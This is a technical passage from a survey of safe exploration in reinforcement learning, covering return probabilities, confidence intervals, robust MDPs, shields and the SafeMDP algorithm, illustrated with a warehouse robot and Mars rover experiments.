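The last row comes from a simpler test. Each possible next state has probability at least τ, so the chance that it never appears in n trials is at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. With six states, the chance of missing at least one is at most 6(1 − τ)ⁿ, which falls below 0.001 after 83 trials at τ = 0.1. The same number of trials is enough for an analogue at distance τ/4, because any distance below τ guarantees matching supports.

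The gap widens as the number of states grows or τ shrinks. Dividing τ by ten multiplies the trials needed to reach the required width by a hundred, but those needed for the counting test by only about ten. With a thousand states and τ still at 0.1, a width of 0.05 takes about 560,000 trials. The counting test takes 88, because a state-action pair can't have more than ten possible next states if each has probability at least 0.1.

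ASE needs many trials partly because its widths serve a second purpose. The agent also has to find a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the best safe one, and it needs the probabilities to do that. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound on the number of samples. Their threshold is also stricter than Lemma 2 requires, since the argument works for any total width below τ. The looser threshold would cut the 8,828 trials to 2,207.

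Ashok and colleagues keep the two tasks apart. Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an event, such as reaching a goal, from simulated runs of a system. Their algorithm uses confidence intervals to estimate how likely each transition is, but it uses a count to decide whether a run is stuck in a set of states. If a pair could leave the set, it would do so with probability at least p_min, their name for τ. The algorithm therefore tries each pair that seems to stay in the set n times, where

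n ≥ ln δ_T / ln(1 − p_min).

At p_min = 0.1 and δ_T = 0.001, this gives 66 trials, which is fewer than 83 because the test checks only whether the pair ever leaves the set, not where it goes.

A comparison of two versions of the algorithm measured how much it helps to know the supports. The "black box" version was given only p_min. The "grey box" version was also given the number of possible next states for each pair, so it could sample a pair until all of them had appeared. Each version had 30 minutes for each of 16 problems and returned an interval for the probability of reaching the goal. The grey-box interval was narrower than 0.01 on 15 problems. The black-box interval was narrower than 0.1 on six, and on five it still ran from 0 to 1. On wlan-0, a model with 2,954 states, both versions explored every state, but the grey-box version found the exact answer while the black-box interval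 was still 0.87 wide.

These algorithms can sample any state-action pair because a disastrous run in a simulator does no harm. ASE's agent may sample only pairs in its safe set, so even a test that needs few trials must draw them all from that set.

### Transitions that are fixed but unknown

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) studies environments where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, but the agent doesn't know which one. Trying a state-action pair once shows where it always leads, so the agent needs neither τ nor a confidence level.

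The agent still needs a way to relate untried state-action pairs to tried ones, and here it uses Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how quickly outcomes can change. If the agent takes the same action from two states a distance d apart, the outcomes are at most L_s × d apart. A second constant, L_a, gives the same kind of bound for different actions taken from one state. The agent knows both constants in advance.

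Each observed transition then limits where an untried pair can lead. If action a′ took the agent from s′ to s″, the outcome of (s, a) lies within

L_s × d(s′, s) + L_a × d(a′, a)

of s″. The outcomes still possible for (s, a) are the states that satisfy this limit for every transition observed so far. As the agent learns, this set can only shrink.

The safe set here consists of states. The agent adds a state if some action there has all its still-possible outcomes in the set, and repeats this step until no more states qualify. Each new state has an action that is certain to lead into the set as it was before that state was added, so following these actions returns the agent to the initial set in a limited number of steps. Planning researchers call this a strong plan. The agent may try an unknown action only if all its still-possible outcomes are in the safe set.

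In the Muddy Jumper, one of the paper's two test environments, a robot on a line can jump up to 12 units either way. The ground is firm between −3 and 3, which is the initial safe set. Beyond that, mud increasingly shortens the jumps, and from 9 outwards the robot can't move. The constants are L_s = 3 and L_a = 1.

Suppose the robot has seen that a jump of −3 from position 3 lands at 0. The same jump from 4 must then land within 3 units of 0. All of those positions are in the safe set, so 4 can be added before the robot has been there, along with everything between 3 and 4. Position 4.2 can't be added yet, because the jump from there could land up to 3.6 units from 0.

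The robot has also seen a jump of 3 from 0 land at 3, so a jump of 4 from 0 must land between 2 and 4, and the robot may take it. It lands at 4 and then jumps by −3, but the mud shortens this jump and the robot lands at 1.5. The same jump from 4.2 must now land between 0.9 and 2.1, so 4.2 joins the safe set as well.

Bıyık and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the next action. Their own method picks the action expected to rule out the most outcomes across all pairs, per step needed to reach and try it. Another picks the action with the largest expected growth of the safe set, a third picks safe actions at random, and a fourth picks any action at random. In the Muddy Jumper, with 101 sampled positions and 121 actions, the largest possible safe set ran from −8.8 to 8.8. Picking any action at random put the robot in an unsafe position after only a few moves. Their method expanded the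 safe set most efficiently.

The other environment, the Hilly Jumper, has slopes that become too steep to climb back over, and jumps of at most 0.3. The safe set starts between −1.2 and 1.2 and could grow to between −6.6 and 6.6. The method that maximized immediate growth reached −6.2 on one side but only 1.7 on the other. It then stayed near the limit it had reached and was still there after 2,000 actions. The paper's method did better, but no method covered the whole safe range within 600 actions.

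Both environments have only one dimension. The method has to explore the edge of the safe set, and the number of states on that edge grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### When τ or an analogy is wrong

All these guarantees depend on numbers the designers supply. Some errors only slow the agent down, such as a τ below the true minimum or a distance Δ that is too large. Bıyık and colleagues note that Lipschitz constants that are too large have the same effect. If L_s were 6 in the Muddy Jumper, the first observation would extend the safe set to 3.5 instead of 4. Errors in the other direction can produce a false certificate, often without any warning.

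Suppose the designers set τ at 0.1 and an action leads to the stairwell once in 10,000 attempts. After 8,828 trials of a perfect analogue, this outcome has a 41% chance of never having appeared. If it hasn't, the agent treats it as impossible and may certify the action. The confidence interval is still correct, because the total error is 0.0002 and the width allows 0.05. But a robot that takes the action 10,000 times has a 63% chance of falling.

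The counting test is more vulnerable to this mistake. With 83 trials, it has a 43% chance of missing an outcome of probability 0.01, which 8,828 trials would almost certainly reveal. ASE's extra samples therefore partly protect against a badly chosen τ.

The data can sometimes show that τ is wrong. If a next state appears once in 8,828 trials, its probability is almost certainly far below 0.1, and every other certificate that relies on the same τ is in doubt. ASE doesn't check τ against the data. It also stops recording a pair's outcomes after m trials, so the estimate omits any next state that first appears later.

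More practice doesn't help if the analogy is wrong. Suppose gusts of wind blow the walker off the high rope on one step in ten, while the air near the ground is still. The true distance between the two pairs is 0.2, but the designers have entered 0. After a million steps on the practice rope, the walker's estimate for the high rope is as wrong as before, but its confidence width is much smaller, and the walker has no evidence of the error until the first fall.

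Designers could easily make a similar mistake with the Muddy Jumper. On the firm ground between −3 and 3, every jump is consistent with L_s = 1, so designers who took measurements only there might supply 1 instead of 3. Suppose the robot has seen jumps from 3 and from −3 land at 0. With the wrong constant, these two observations would certify every position out to 6 on both sides. The next round would certify every position out to 9, where the robot can't move. A jump of 9 from position 0 would then appear safe, because its predicted landing range, −3 to 9, lies within the certified set, but the robot would land at 9 and get stuck.

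A shorter jump to 4 would have exposed the error. Jumps of −3 from 3 and from 4 land 1.5 units apart, but L_s = 1 allows a difference of only 1. Even if such a comparison reveals no error, the constant may still be wrong for ground the robot hasn't visited. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the constants as it explores, but they say the safety guarantee would then no longer be deterministic.

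An agent can test an analogy in a similar way by sampling both pairs, if both are already in its safe set. If the two estimates differ by more than Δ plus the two confidence widths, the analogy is almost certainly wrong. The agent can't run this test on the pair it wants to certify, because it isn't allowed to try that pair yet.

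## Certain return and return with a chosen probability

If an agent must be certain that it can return, it may have no safe set. Suppose every action of the warehouse robot, even staying at its dock, had a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking it. The designers would then have no safe state to start it in. Moldovan and Abbeel think most environments are like this, because some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break a physical system. Designers can leave such events out of the model or let the agent accept a limited risk. In the second case, the agent has to work out how likely it is to return.

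### The return probability

The return probability of a state, V(s), is the highest probability, over all policies, of getting back to the safe set without a dangerous action. It is 1 in the safe set and 0 in a state with no harmless action. In every other state it satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the maximum is over harmless actions. The return probability of a pair (s, a) is the sum on the right for that action.

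In the warehouse example, V(H) and V(B) are 1 and V(D) is 0. At the sticking door, V(C) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × V(C), so V(C) is also 1. At the bottom of the icy ramp, action x gives 0.9 and action y leaves the robot where it is, so V(F) = max(0.9, V(F)). Any probability from 0.9 to 1 solves this equation, and any probability solves V(E) = V(E), the equation for the locked yard. The true return probabilities are the smallest solutions, 0.9 for F and 0 for E.

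A program can find the smallest solutions by starting with 1 in the safe set and 0 everywhere else, then applying the equation repeatedly. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that after i rounds, each value is the highest probability of reaching the target, here the safe set, within i steps. The value at C goes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a program should check the supports instead to determine whether return is certain.

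| Pairs | Return probability | Passes at 0.95 | Passes at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (H, a), (B, r), (C, r) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| (H, b), (H, d), (F, x), (F, y) | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| (H, c), (E, stay) | 0 | No | No |

A threshold of 0.95 admits three of the nine harmless pairs, the same three that Algorithm 2 adds. Lowering it to 0.9 admits seven, including (F, y). That pair passes because the return probability assumes that the agent makes the best choices from then on, and the robot can still choose x later.

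### How small risks add up

The seven pairs that pass at 0.9 don't form a closed set, since (H, b) can lead to the stairwell. Each use of (H, b) carries a separate 0.1 chance of a fall. The robot survives ten uses with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and after seven it is more likely than not to have fallen. To complete 1,000 trips with probability 0.95, it would need a return probability of about 0.99995 on each trip.

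Roderick and colleagues warn against mistaking a high probability of safety at each step for safety over the whole run. They say that an agent with only the per-step guarantee is certain to take a dangerous action eventually. This is true if the actual risk per step stays above some fixed positive number. If the risk shrinks fast enough, or the agent stops taking risks, the agent may never take a dangerous action.

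ASE's own guarantee also contains a probability, but it concerns errors in the agent's model and doesn't apply separately to each trip. With δ at 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the agent's confidence intervals is wrong. If they are all right, the robot is safe on every trip from the dock.

Even this kind of risk can add up if an agent keeps recalculating its intervals. Kueffner and colleagues found that most published methods for estimating such probabilities use their full allowance for error at every recalculation, which invalidates the methods' proofs. They compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. ASE avoids the mistake by dividing δ among all its intervals in advance.

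Looking only a fixed number of steps ahead can also miss risks. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied a shield, which blocks an agent's riskier actions. Their shield normally allowed an action only if the agent could stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 0.95, and it ignored risks already taken. In one test, the agent chose between two roads and followed its choice for 100 steps. One road was safe, and the other gave a higher reward but could end in an unsafe state. The trained agent had no unsafe episodes when h was 100 or more, but when h was 75 or less, 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield.

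*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk over the whole run with a violation budget. Whenever the agent acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets can't exceed the agent's remaining budget. A state where harm is certain needs a budget of 1.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts with a budget of 0.19 for falling down the stairwell. If it takes (H, b), it must set aside 0.1 × 1 for D. That leaves 0.09 for the 90% chance of reaching B, so its budget at B is 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1. A second use of (H, b) brings the budget to zero, after which the robot can take only actions with no risk of a fall. The starting budget equals the chance of falling in two uses, 1 − 0.9².

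To keep running indefinitely, a robot must eventually reach a state from which it is certain to stay safe. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves a similar result for a class of systems with random disturbances. If such a system has any positive chance of staying within its limits forever, there is a set of states from which it is certain to do so. A return probability threshold below 1 can therefore allow a limited number of risky trips, but an agent that explores indefinitely still needs somewhere it can operate without risk.

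### Beliefs and the recall time

Moldovan and Abbeel apply the threshold to a whole policy. Their agent has a belief β, a probability distribution over possible MDPs. The belief can link different transitions. For example, a rover that sees that one square of ground is high learns something about every move onto that square.

The agent leaves its home state s₀ under an outbound policy π_o. Its operators recall it at time T, perhaps because fuel is running low, and it switches to a return policy π_r. Moldovan and Abbeel assume a recall probability of 1 − γ at each step, so γ = 0.999 gives an average recall time of about 1,000 steps. They note that a fixed recall time would also work.

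The outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

E_β E_π_o [ P(π_r reaches s₀ from S_T) ] ≥ δ,

where S_T is the agent's state at recall. The outer average is over the possible MDPs and the inner one over where the agent may be when the call comes. A crash on the way out counts as a failure, because a crashed agent can't return. Here δ = 0.98 means a 98% chance of getting back, whereas ASE's δ is the permitted chance of failure.

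### Three definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel show that the simpler approach of listing the safe pairs and forbidding the rest doesn't work when return is uncertain. In their counterexample, two policies begin with the same state-action pair, but one returns with probability 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap.

The warehouse robot has the same problem. If it takes (H, b) once, comes home and stays there, then at any time it can return home if recalled with probability at least 0.9. If it takes (H, b) on every trip, it eventually falls. Both policies use the same pair, so no label on the pair can distinguish them. The robot also can't combine plans freely, because trips through (H, b) and (H, d) each end safely with probability 0.9, but a run that includes both ends safely with probability 0.81.

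This objection doesn't apply when return is certain. If an agent has stayed within a safe, communicating set, some policy takes it home with probability 1 from wherever it is recalled. How often the agent has used each pair doesn't matter, because any number of 1s multiplied together is still 1. Every policy within the set is safe, so ASE can store a set of pairs without tracking the agent's history.

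Moldovan and Abbeel require one return policy for all the MDPs in the belief. A weaker definition would require only that each possible MDP have some return policy, which may differ from one MDP to the next. Suppose a skier is considering a valley with two ways out, one leading home and the other into a crevasse, and has no idea which is which. The valley meets the weaker definition because each possible MDP has a safe way out, but the skier has to guess which one it is and gets home with probability 0.5.

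A third approach averages the possible MDPs into one and plans with that. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the door at C is unlocked or locked for the night, and considers both equally likely. In the average model, each push independently opens the door with probability 0.5, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually. But if the door is locked, every push fails, so the robot actually has a 50% chance of being stuck until morning.

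### Why the exact constraint is hard to check

An agent that knows the MDP can compute return probabilities efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that when the agent instead has a belief over many MDPs, deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that works in all cases.

The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, such as "U₁ is true or U₂ is false or U₃ is true". The formula is true when at least one condition in every clause holds.

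The problem is like crossing a river that has one row of three stepping stones for each clause. Each stone stands for a condition, and the agent can move on from it only if that condition holds. The agent starts at home on one bank, crosses by an easy route and waits on the other bank until it is recalled. It must then return over the stones without knowing which conditions hold.

A return policy must pick a stone in every row. It has some chance of success only if all the chosen conditions can hold together, and such a choice exists exactly when the formula can be true. A method for checking the safety of the outbound trip would therefore also solve 3SAT.

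The printed proof has a gap. It lets the agent stay at home, which is always safe, so it shows that checking a given outbound policy is hard, but not that deciding whether a safe policy exists is hard. Removing the option of staying home and fixing the recall for just after the crossing makes the second problem equally hard. The construction also needs a very low safety level, because with k variables the best return policy may succeed in only one of 2ᵏ cases, so the proof doesn't show that typical problems at δ = 0.98 are hard.

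### A penalty for uncertain moves

Moldovan and Abbeel get around the difficulty with a stricter constraint that an agent can check efficiently. They plan with the average model, but subtract a penalty whenever the agent makes a move whose outcome probabilities it doesn't know. The correction is

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β[min(0, P(s, a, s′) − p(s, a, s′))],

where P is the unknown transition probability and p is its average under the belief. Each term measures how far the true probability may fall short of the average. The correction is zero if the agent knows the probabilities and negative otherwise. Their Theorem 2 shows that the penalized average model never overestimates a policy's true expected value, provided that value lies between 0 and 1 in every possible MDP. A return probability always does.

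The door that may be locked opens with probability 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. In half the cases, the probability is 0.5 below this average, which contributes −0.25 to σ. The chance of staying at C contributes another −0.25, so σ is −0.5. In the average model, the robot needs two pushes on average, so the total penalty is 1. This lowers the estimated return probability from 1 to 0, while the true probability is 0.5. If the door is unlocked with probability 0.8, the same calculation gives 0.6 instead of 0.8. In both cases, the estimated probability of failure is twice the true one.

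The agent can now solve the problem in two steps.

1. It finds the best return policy in the average model, with a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalty σ for each uncertain move. This gives a lower bound v(s) on the return probability from every state.
2. It finds the outbound policy with the highest exploration reward among those that satisfy

E[ Σ_t γᵗ ((1 − γ) v(S_t) + γ σ(S_t, A_t)) ] ≥ δ.

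The factor γᵗ(1 − γ) is the probability that recall comes at time step t, so the first term averages the return bound over the states the agent may be in when it is recalled. The second term penalizes uncertain moves made before recall. The first step is to solve an ordinary MDP and the second is to solve an MDP with one constraint. Linear programming solves both efficiently.

The agent may reject trips that are safe enough. The solution is also often a random mixture of actions, and Moldovan and Abbeel found that following it could make the agent wander. They therefore have the agent take the proposed action that scores best on safety. They add that the same framework can require return within a fixed number of steps, which would rule out routes that are certain to lead home but take impractically long.

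The agent replans after every step, and in the printed algorithm its current state becomes the new home each time. The level δ therefore applies to each plan separately. An agent at δ = 0.98 could accept up to a 2% risk with each new plan, and the paper gives no bound on the total risk over the whole exploration.

### Grid worlds and Mars

The first experiment used grids in which each square had a random height from 1 to 5. The agent could step down any distance but climb only one level at a time, so it could get trapped in a pit. On entering a square, it saw the heights of the neighbouring squares. The plain explorer was a version of R-MAX that favoured moves that would reveal many unknown squares.

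In one grid, the agent could return safely from a move east for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the true return probability was 0.8. The penalty doubled the estimated risk from 0.2 to 0.4, so the agent would make the move only at a safety level of about 0.6 or below. In another grid, where the plain explorer got stuck, the safe explorer first rejected a move because it had found no way back, then accepted it after seeing more of the map.

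Moldovan and Abbeel also compared explorers on randomly generated grids, ranging from 1,000 grids of 10 × 10 squares to 20 grids of 40 × 40 squares. Agents with the safety constraint uncovered a larger share of the map, because agents without it tended to trap themselves early.

The second experiment simulated a rover on a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, divided into squares of 20 by 20 metres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It started with height estimates from orbital images and measured nearby ground more precisely as it drove. The table shows how much each version reduced, over 15,000 steps, the entropy of the height map, a measure of the rover's remaining uncertainty.

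| Safety constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| Average model without penalty, 0.98 | As poor as with no constraint | 2.55 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Compared with that rover, the constrained one learned more than twice as much at δ = 0.98 and about eleven times as much at δ = 0.70. At δ = 1 it could not explore safely, because its height estimates were always somewhat uncertain. Using the average model without the penalty made the constraint ineffective in practice, even at δ = 0.98.

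The planning times are short enough for a rover that needs many minutes to cross one square. However, the results come from a single area and measure what the rover learned, not how often it became unable to return. They support using some constraint rather than none, but they don't show whether 0.70 is a sensible level.

### The worst case over a set of models

A belief requires designers to say how likely each possible MDP is. If the agent has only confidence intervals, it can instead ask for the return probability in the worst model that the data still allow. A robust MDP gives each state-action pair a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible next-state distributions. In an interval MDP, each transition has a lower and an upper bound. The worst-case return probability satisfies

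V(s) = max_a min_{q ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_s′ q(s′) V(s′).

The agent picks the best action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the least favourable distribution. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the calculation as ordinary value iteration with an extra minimization in each round. The model checkers PRISM and Storm implement it, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026).

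For a confidence width, the opponent solves the minimization by moving probability from the best next states to the worst, up to half the width. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) gives this solution for the corresponding problem of maximizing danger. If the robot estimates that (H, b) leads to B with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1, and the width is 0.05, the worst-case probabilities are 0.875 and 0.125. The pair then fails a threshold of 0.9 but passes one of 0.85.

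If the robot knows the supports, the opponent can't lower the return probability of (H, a) this way. Moving probability between B and C makes no difference, because return from both is certain. If the robot can't rule out a fall, the opponent can send 2.5% of the probability to D on every move, including every push at the sticking door. The worst-case return probability of (H, a) then drops from 1 to about 0.94, and the pair fails the 0.95 threshold.

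In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) call an interval MDP stable if every transition either is impossible or has a lower probability bound above zero. The opponent then can't add or remove transitions, so checking whether return is certain gives the same answer as in an ordinary MDP. They tested their algorithms on drone and spacecraft models with up to 7,200 states and nearly 15 million transitions. Checking for certainty was relatively quick, and computing the probabilities took most of the time.

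Worst-case reasoning can be more pessimistic than reasoning from a belief. The table applies each definition to the door that may be locked and the valley with two exits. For the worst case, the robot and the skier know only that each uncertain move may always work or may never work.

| Definition of return probability | Door, locked or unlocked | Valley, one safe exit |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 1 | 0.5 |
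| A separate return policy for each MDP | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel's definition | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average model with the penalty σ | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case, each pair treated separately | 0 | 0 |

In the valley, the worst-case probability of return is 0 because the opponent can block both exits, although the skier knows that one is open. Treating each pair separately keeps the calculation tractable but discards what the agent knows about how transitions are linked. The method in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) is designed to keep some of this knowledge. Solving the fully linked problem is very hard, so the method uses a series of simplifications, each of which still gives a valid guarantee. On standard benchmarks, its estimates were substantially tighter than those from separate intervals.

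### Return probabilities from learned intervals

If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's value in the true MDP. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) states that, with probability at least 1 − β, a policy computed from a learned model does at least as well in the true MDP as its computed value, where β is now the permitted chance of error.

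Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use learned intervals to bound the probability of breaking a safety rule. They sampled each state-action pair between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator and built intervals with an overall confidence of 0.95. In one version, the agent knew which transitions were possible. In the other, it knew only a minimum transition probability and had to sample until the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed next states left too little probability for any other next state.

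They tested the shields on two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pacman. Shields built from intervals met the required safety level, while shields built from point estimates often violated it when the number of samples was small or moderate. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, too few to confirm a small failure rate, so the proof is stronger evidence for the interval shields than the experiments are.

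Narrower intervals would make this approach less restrictive. Kueffner and colleagues developed intervals that remain valid however often the agent recalculates them. Their method needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method. However, like Hamel-De le Court's group, they assume the agent can collect data without regard to safety.

Brorholt and colleagues dropped that assumption and updated the shield while the agent learned in its environment. The agent knew which transitions were possible but not their probabilities. In one test, it had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, 99.2% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 3.9% with the learned worst-case shield and 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities. But the agent earned an average reward of only 8.27 with the learned shield, while it earned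 19.86 with the shield that used the true probabilities.

The learned shield was too strict because it did not distinguish dangerous actions from ones the agent had hardly tried. It blocked both, so the agent never collected the data needed to show that a rarely tried action was harmless. The researchers therefore let the agent pick a random action on 5% of its steps, including actions the shield would have blocked, so the guarantee no longer held during training.

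## When it is unknown which states are dangerous

A Mars rover knows where each action leads, but engineers can't tell from Earth exactly where the ground is too steep for it, so it has to learn from noisy measurements which places are dangerous. The agent in Roderick and colleagues' method instead knows which states are dangerous and has to learn where its actions lead.

Turchetta and colleagues developed the SafeMDP algorithm for this case. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s) and is safe if r(s) is at least a threshold h. Each action has a single known next state, so SafeMDP can work with sets of states instead of state-action pairs. If the danger also depends on the action, as on a slope that a rover can descend but not climb, Turchetta and colleagues insert an extra state between the action and its outcome and give it the action's safety value.

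### Estimating safety from nearby measurements

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements. It gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every point, including unmeasured points. The user supplies a kernel k(s, s′), which sets how closely the function's values at two points are related. Usually, values at nearby points are closely related and values at distant points are almost unrelated.

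Suppose the function is zero on average and the agent has made one measurement y at s′, with noise variance σ². The GP then gives

estimate at s = k(s, s′) y / (k(s′, s′) + σ²)

variance at s = k(s, s) − k(s, s′)² / (k(s′, s′) + σ²).

With more measurements, the formulas have the same form but use matrices. In their Mars experiment, Turchetta and colleagues modelled the height of the ground with a standard deviation of 10 metres before any measurement and assumed measurement noise of 0.075 metres. After one measurement, these formulas and their kernel give a standard deviation of about 0.075 metres for the measured square, 0.89 metres for a square one metre away and 7 metres for a square ten metres away.

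SafeMDP uses these numbers to form a confidence interval that extends √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, from a lower bound l(s) to an upper bound u(s). A larger β makes the agent more cautious. After each measurement, the algorithm keeps only the overlap between the new interval and the old one. The lower bound therefore never falls, so a state classed as safe remains classed as safe even if later measurements look worse.

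The Lipschitz constant L extends this knowledge to other states. Bıyık and colleagues use such constants to limit where an untried action can lead, but here L limits how much the safety value can change per unit of distance. SafeMDP classes a state s as safe if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two states. For example, if a floor can certainly hold 100 kg at one spot and its strength changes by at most 10 kg per metre, it can hold at least 70 kg three metres away.

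### Safe, reachable and returnable

A state joins the safe set only if it meets three conditions.

- **Safe:** SafeMDP has classed the state as safe by the rule above.
- **Reachable:** one action leads to it from a state in the current safe set.
- **Returnable:** a path through states classed as safe leads from it back to the current safe set.

The reach operator covers only one step from the current safe set. The return operator also covers one step, but SafeMDP applies it repeatedly. It first finds states classed as safe from which one action leads into the current safe set, then states classed as safe from which one action leads to those, and continues until it finds no more. The new safe set contains the states that are classed as safe, can be reached in one step from the current safe set, and can return to it through states classed as safe.

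Algorithm 2 needs a closure loop because an action that usually leads back to the safe set might sometimes lead elsewhere. In a deterministic MDP, an agent that follows a path back to the safe set is certain to reach it, so one run of the return operator is enough.

Suppose a delivery robot works in an icy car park with four squares and one-way lanes:

```
1 → 2
↑   ↓
4 ← 3
```

The robot starts on square 1, where it can also stay. The safety value is how far the grip exceeds the minimum the robot needs, so the threshold is 0. Grip changes by at most 1 per square of distance, and squares 1 and 3 are two apart. After some measurements on square 1, the grip there is between 1.5 and 3.1. The table shows the lowest possible grip on the other squares, first with these measurements and then after further measurements narrow the interval to between 2.1 and 2.5.

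| Square | Distance from 1 | Lowest grip at first | Lowest grip later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

At first, SafeMDP classifies square 2 as safe, and the robot can reach it in one move. But the only way back is through square 3, which may be too slippery. Square 2 therefore fails the return condition, and the robot stays on square 1. Square 4 has a safe way back but fails the reach condition, because no lane leads to it from square 1.

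The later measurements are enough to class square 3 as safe. The return operator now finds square 4, which leads to 1; then square 3, which leads to 4; and finally square 2. Only square 2 is one move from the old safe set, so only square 2 joins in this round. Squares 3 and 4 can follow in the next two rounds.

The example also shows two slips in the paper. First, the text describes a search for routes within the safe set, but after this round no such route leads from square 2 back to square 1. The printed algorithm instead searches all states classed as safe, which is what the proof covers. Second, the printed algorithm stops when no further measurement could lead to another state being classed as safe. In the example, this happens before squares 3 and 4 have joined the safe set, so the designers should make the algorithm repeat the three operators until the safe set stops growing.

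### Measurements that can enlarge the safe set

Measuring every safe state precisely would waste time, because many measurements can't make the safe set any larger. SafeMDP therefore looks for expanders. A state s in the safe set is an expander if at least one state s′ that SafeMDP hasn't yet classed as safe satisfies

u(s) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h.

SafeMDP could class s′ as safe if the true value at s were as high as the data allow. Square 1 is an expander at first because its grip could be as high as 3.1, which would mean a grip of at least 1.1 on square 3. If the upper bound were 1.9, more measurements on square 1 could never show that square 3 is safe.

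SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest confidence interval, sends the agent there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the GP. It repeats this until no expander's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy ε. The selection rule is meant to make each measurement as informative as possible, but it ignores travel distance, so the agent may have to cross the whole safe region between measurements.

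### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem states that SafeMDP explores safely and completely, with probability at least 1 − δ. It rests on several assumptions:

- The initial safe set contains at least one state, all its states are safe, and the agent can travel between any two of them without leaving the set.
- The safety value obeys the Lipschitz constant L. It is also smooth enough for the chosen kernel, with a measure of its roughness (the squared norm that belongs to the kernel) no larger than a known number B.
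- The measurement noise averages zero whatever the agent has seen before, and it never exceeds σ.
- At measurement t, the agent uses β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ), where γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide about the safety values.

Under these assumptions, every state the agent visits is safe. After a limited number of measurements, its safe set also satisfies

R_ε ⊆ safe set ⊆ R₀.

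R₀ is the set of states the agent could add by applying the three operators repeatedly if it knew the safety value of every state in its safe set exactly. R_ε is the set it could add if it had to subtract an error of ε from each value. The agent therefore adds every state that it could justify with measurements accurate to ε, and no state that it couldn't justify with perfect measurements.

A small ε can still make a large difference to R_ε. Suppose the true grip on square 1 is 2.3. If ε is 0.2, square 3 has a grip of at least 2.3 − 0.2 − 2 = 0.1, so R_ε contains all four squares. If ε is 0.5, this lower bound falls to −0.2, and the agent can't class square 3 as safe. The theorem then guarantees only square 1, because squares 2 and 4 depend on square 3. In a larger environment, the agent may be unable to reach anything beyond a narrow bridge if it can't measure the bridge accurately enough.

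The theorem's limit on the number of measurements is the smallest t for which

t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C |R₀| / ε²,

where |R₀| is the number of states in R₀ and C depends only on the noise. Halving ε takes at least four times as many measurements under this bound. The number also rises when safety values can change sharply between neighbouring states, since the agent then learns less about one state from another.

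SafeMDP estimates safety with the GP and finds routes separately with an ordinary shortest-path search, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's method has to solve a large linear program at every step. SafeMDP can separate the two calculations because the transitions are deterministic and the agent knows them.

### The Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. They divided the area into one-metre squares, compared with 20-metre squares in Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars study. The simulated rover could move up, down, left or right. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees, or a rise of 0.47 metres per square.

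The rover started on fairly flat ground. One corner of the map had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe action.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| SafeMDP without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of this area |
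| Safety without return | Soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
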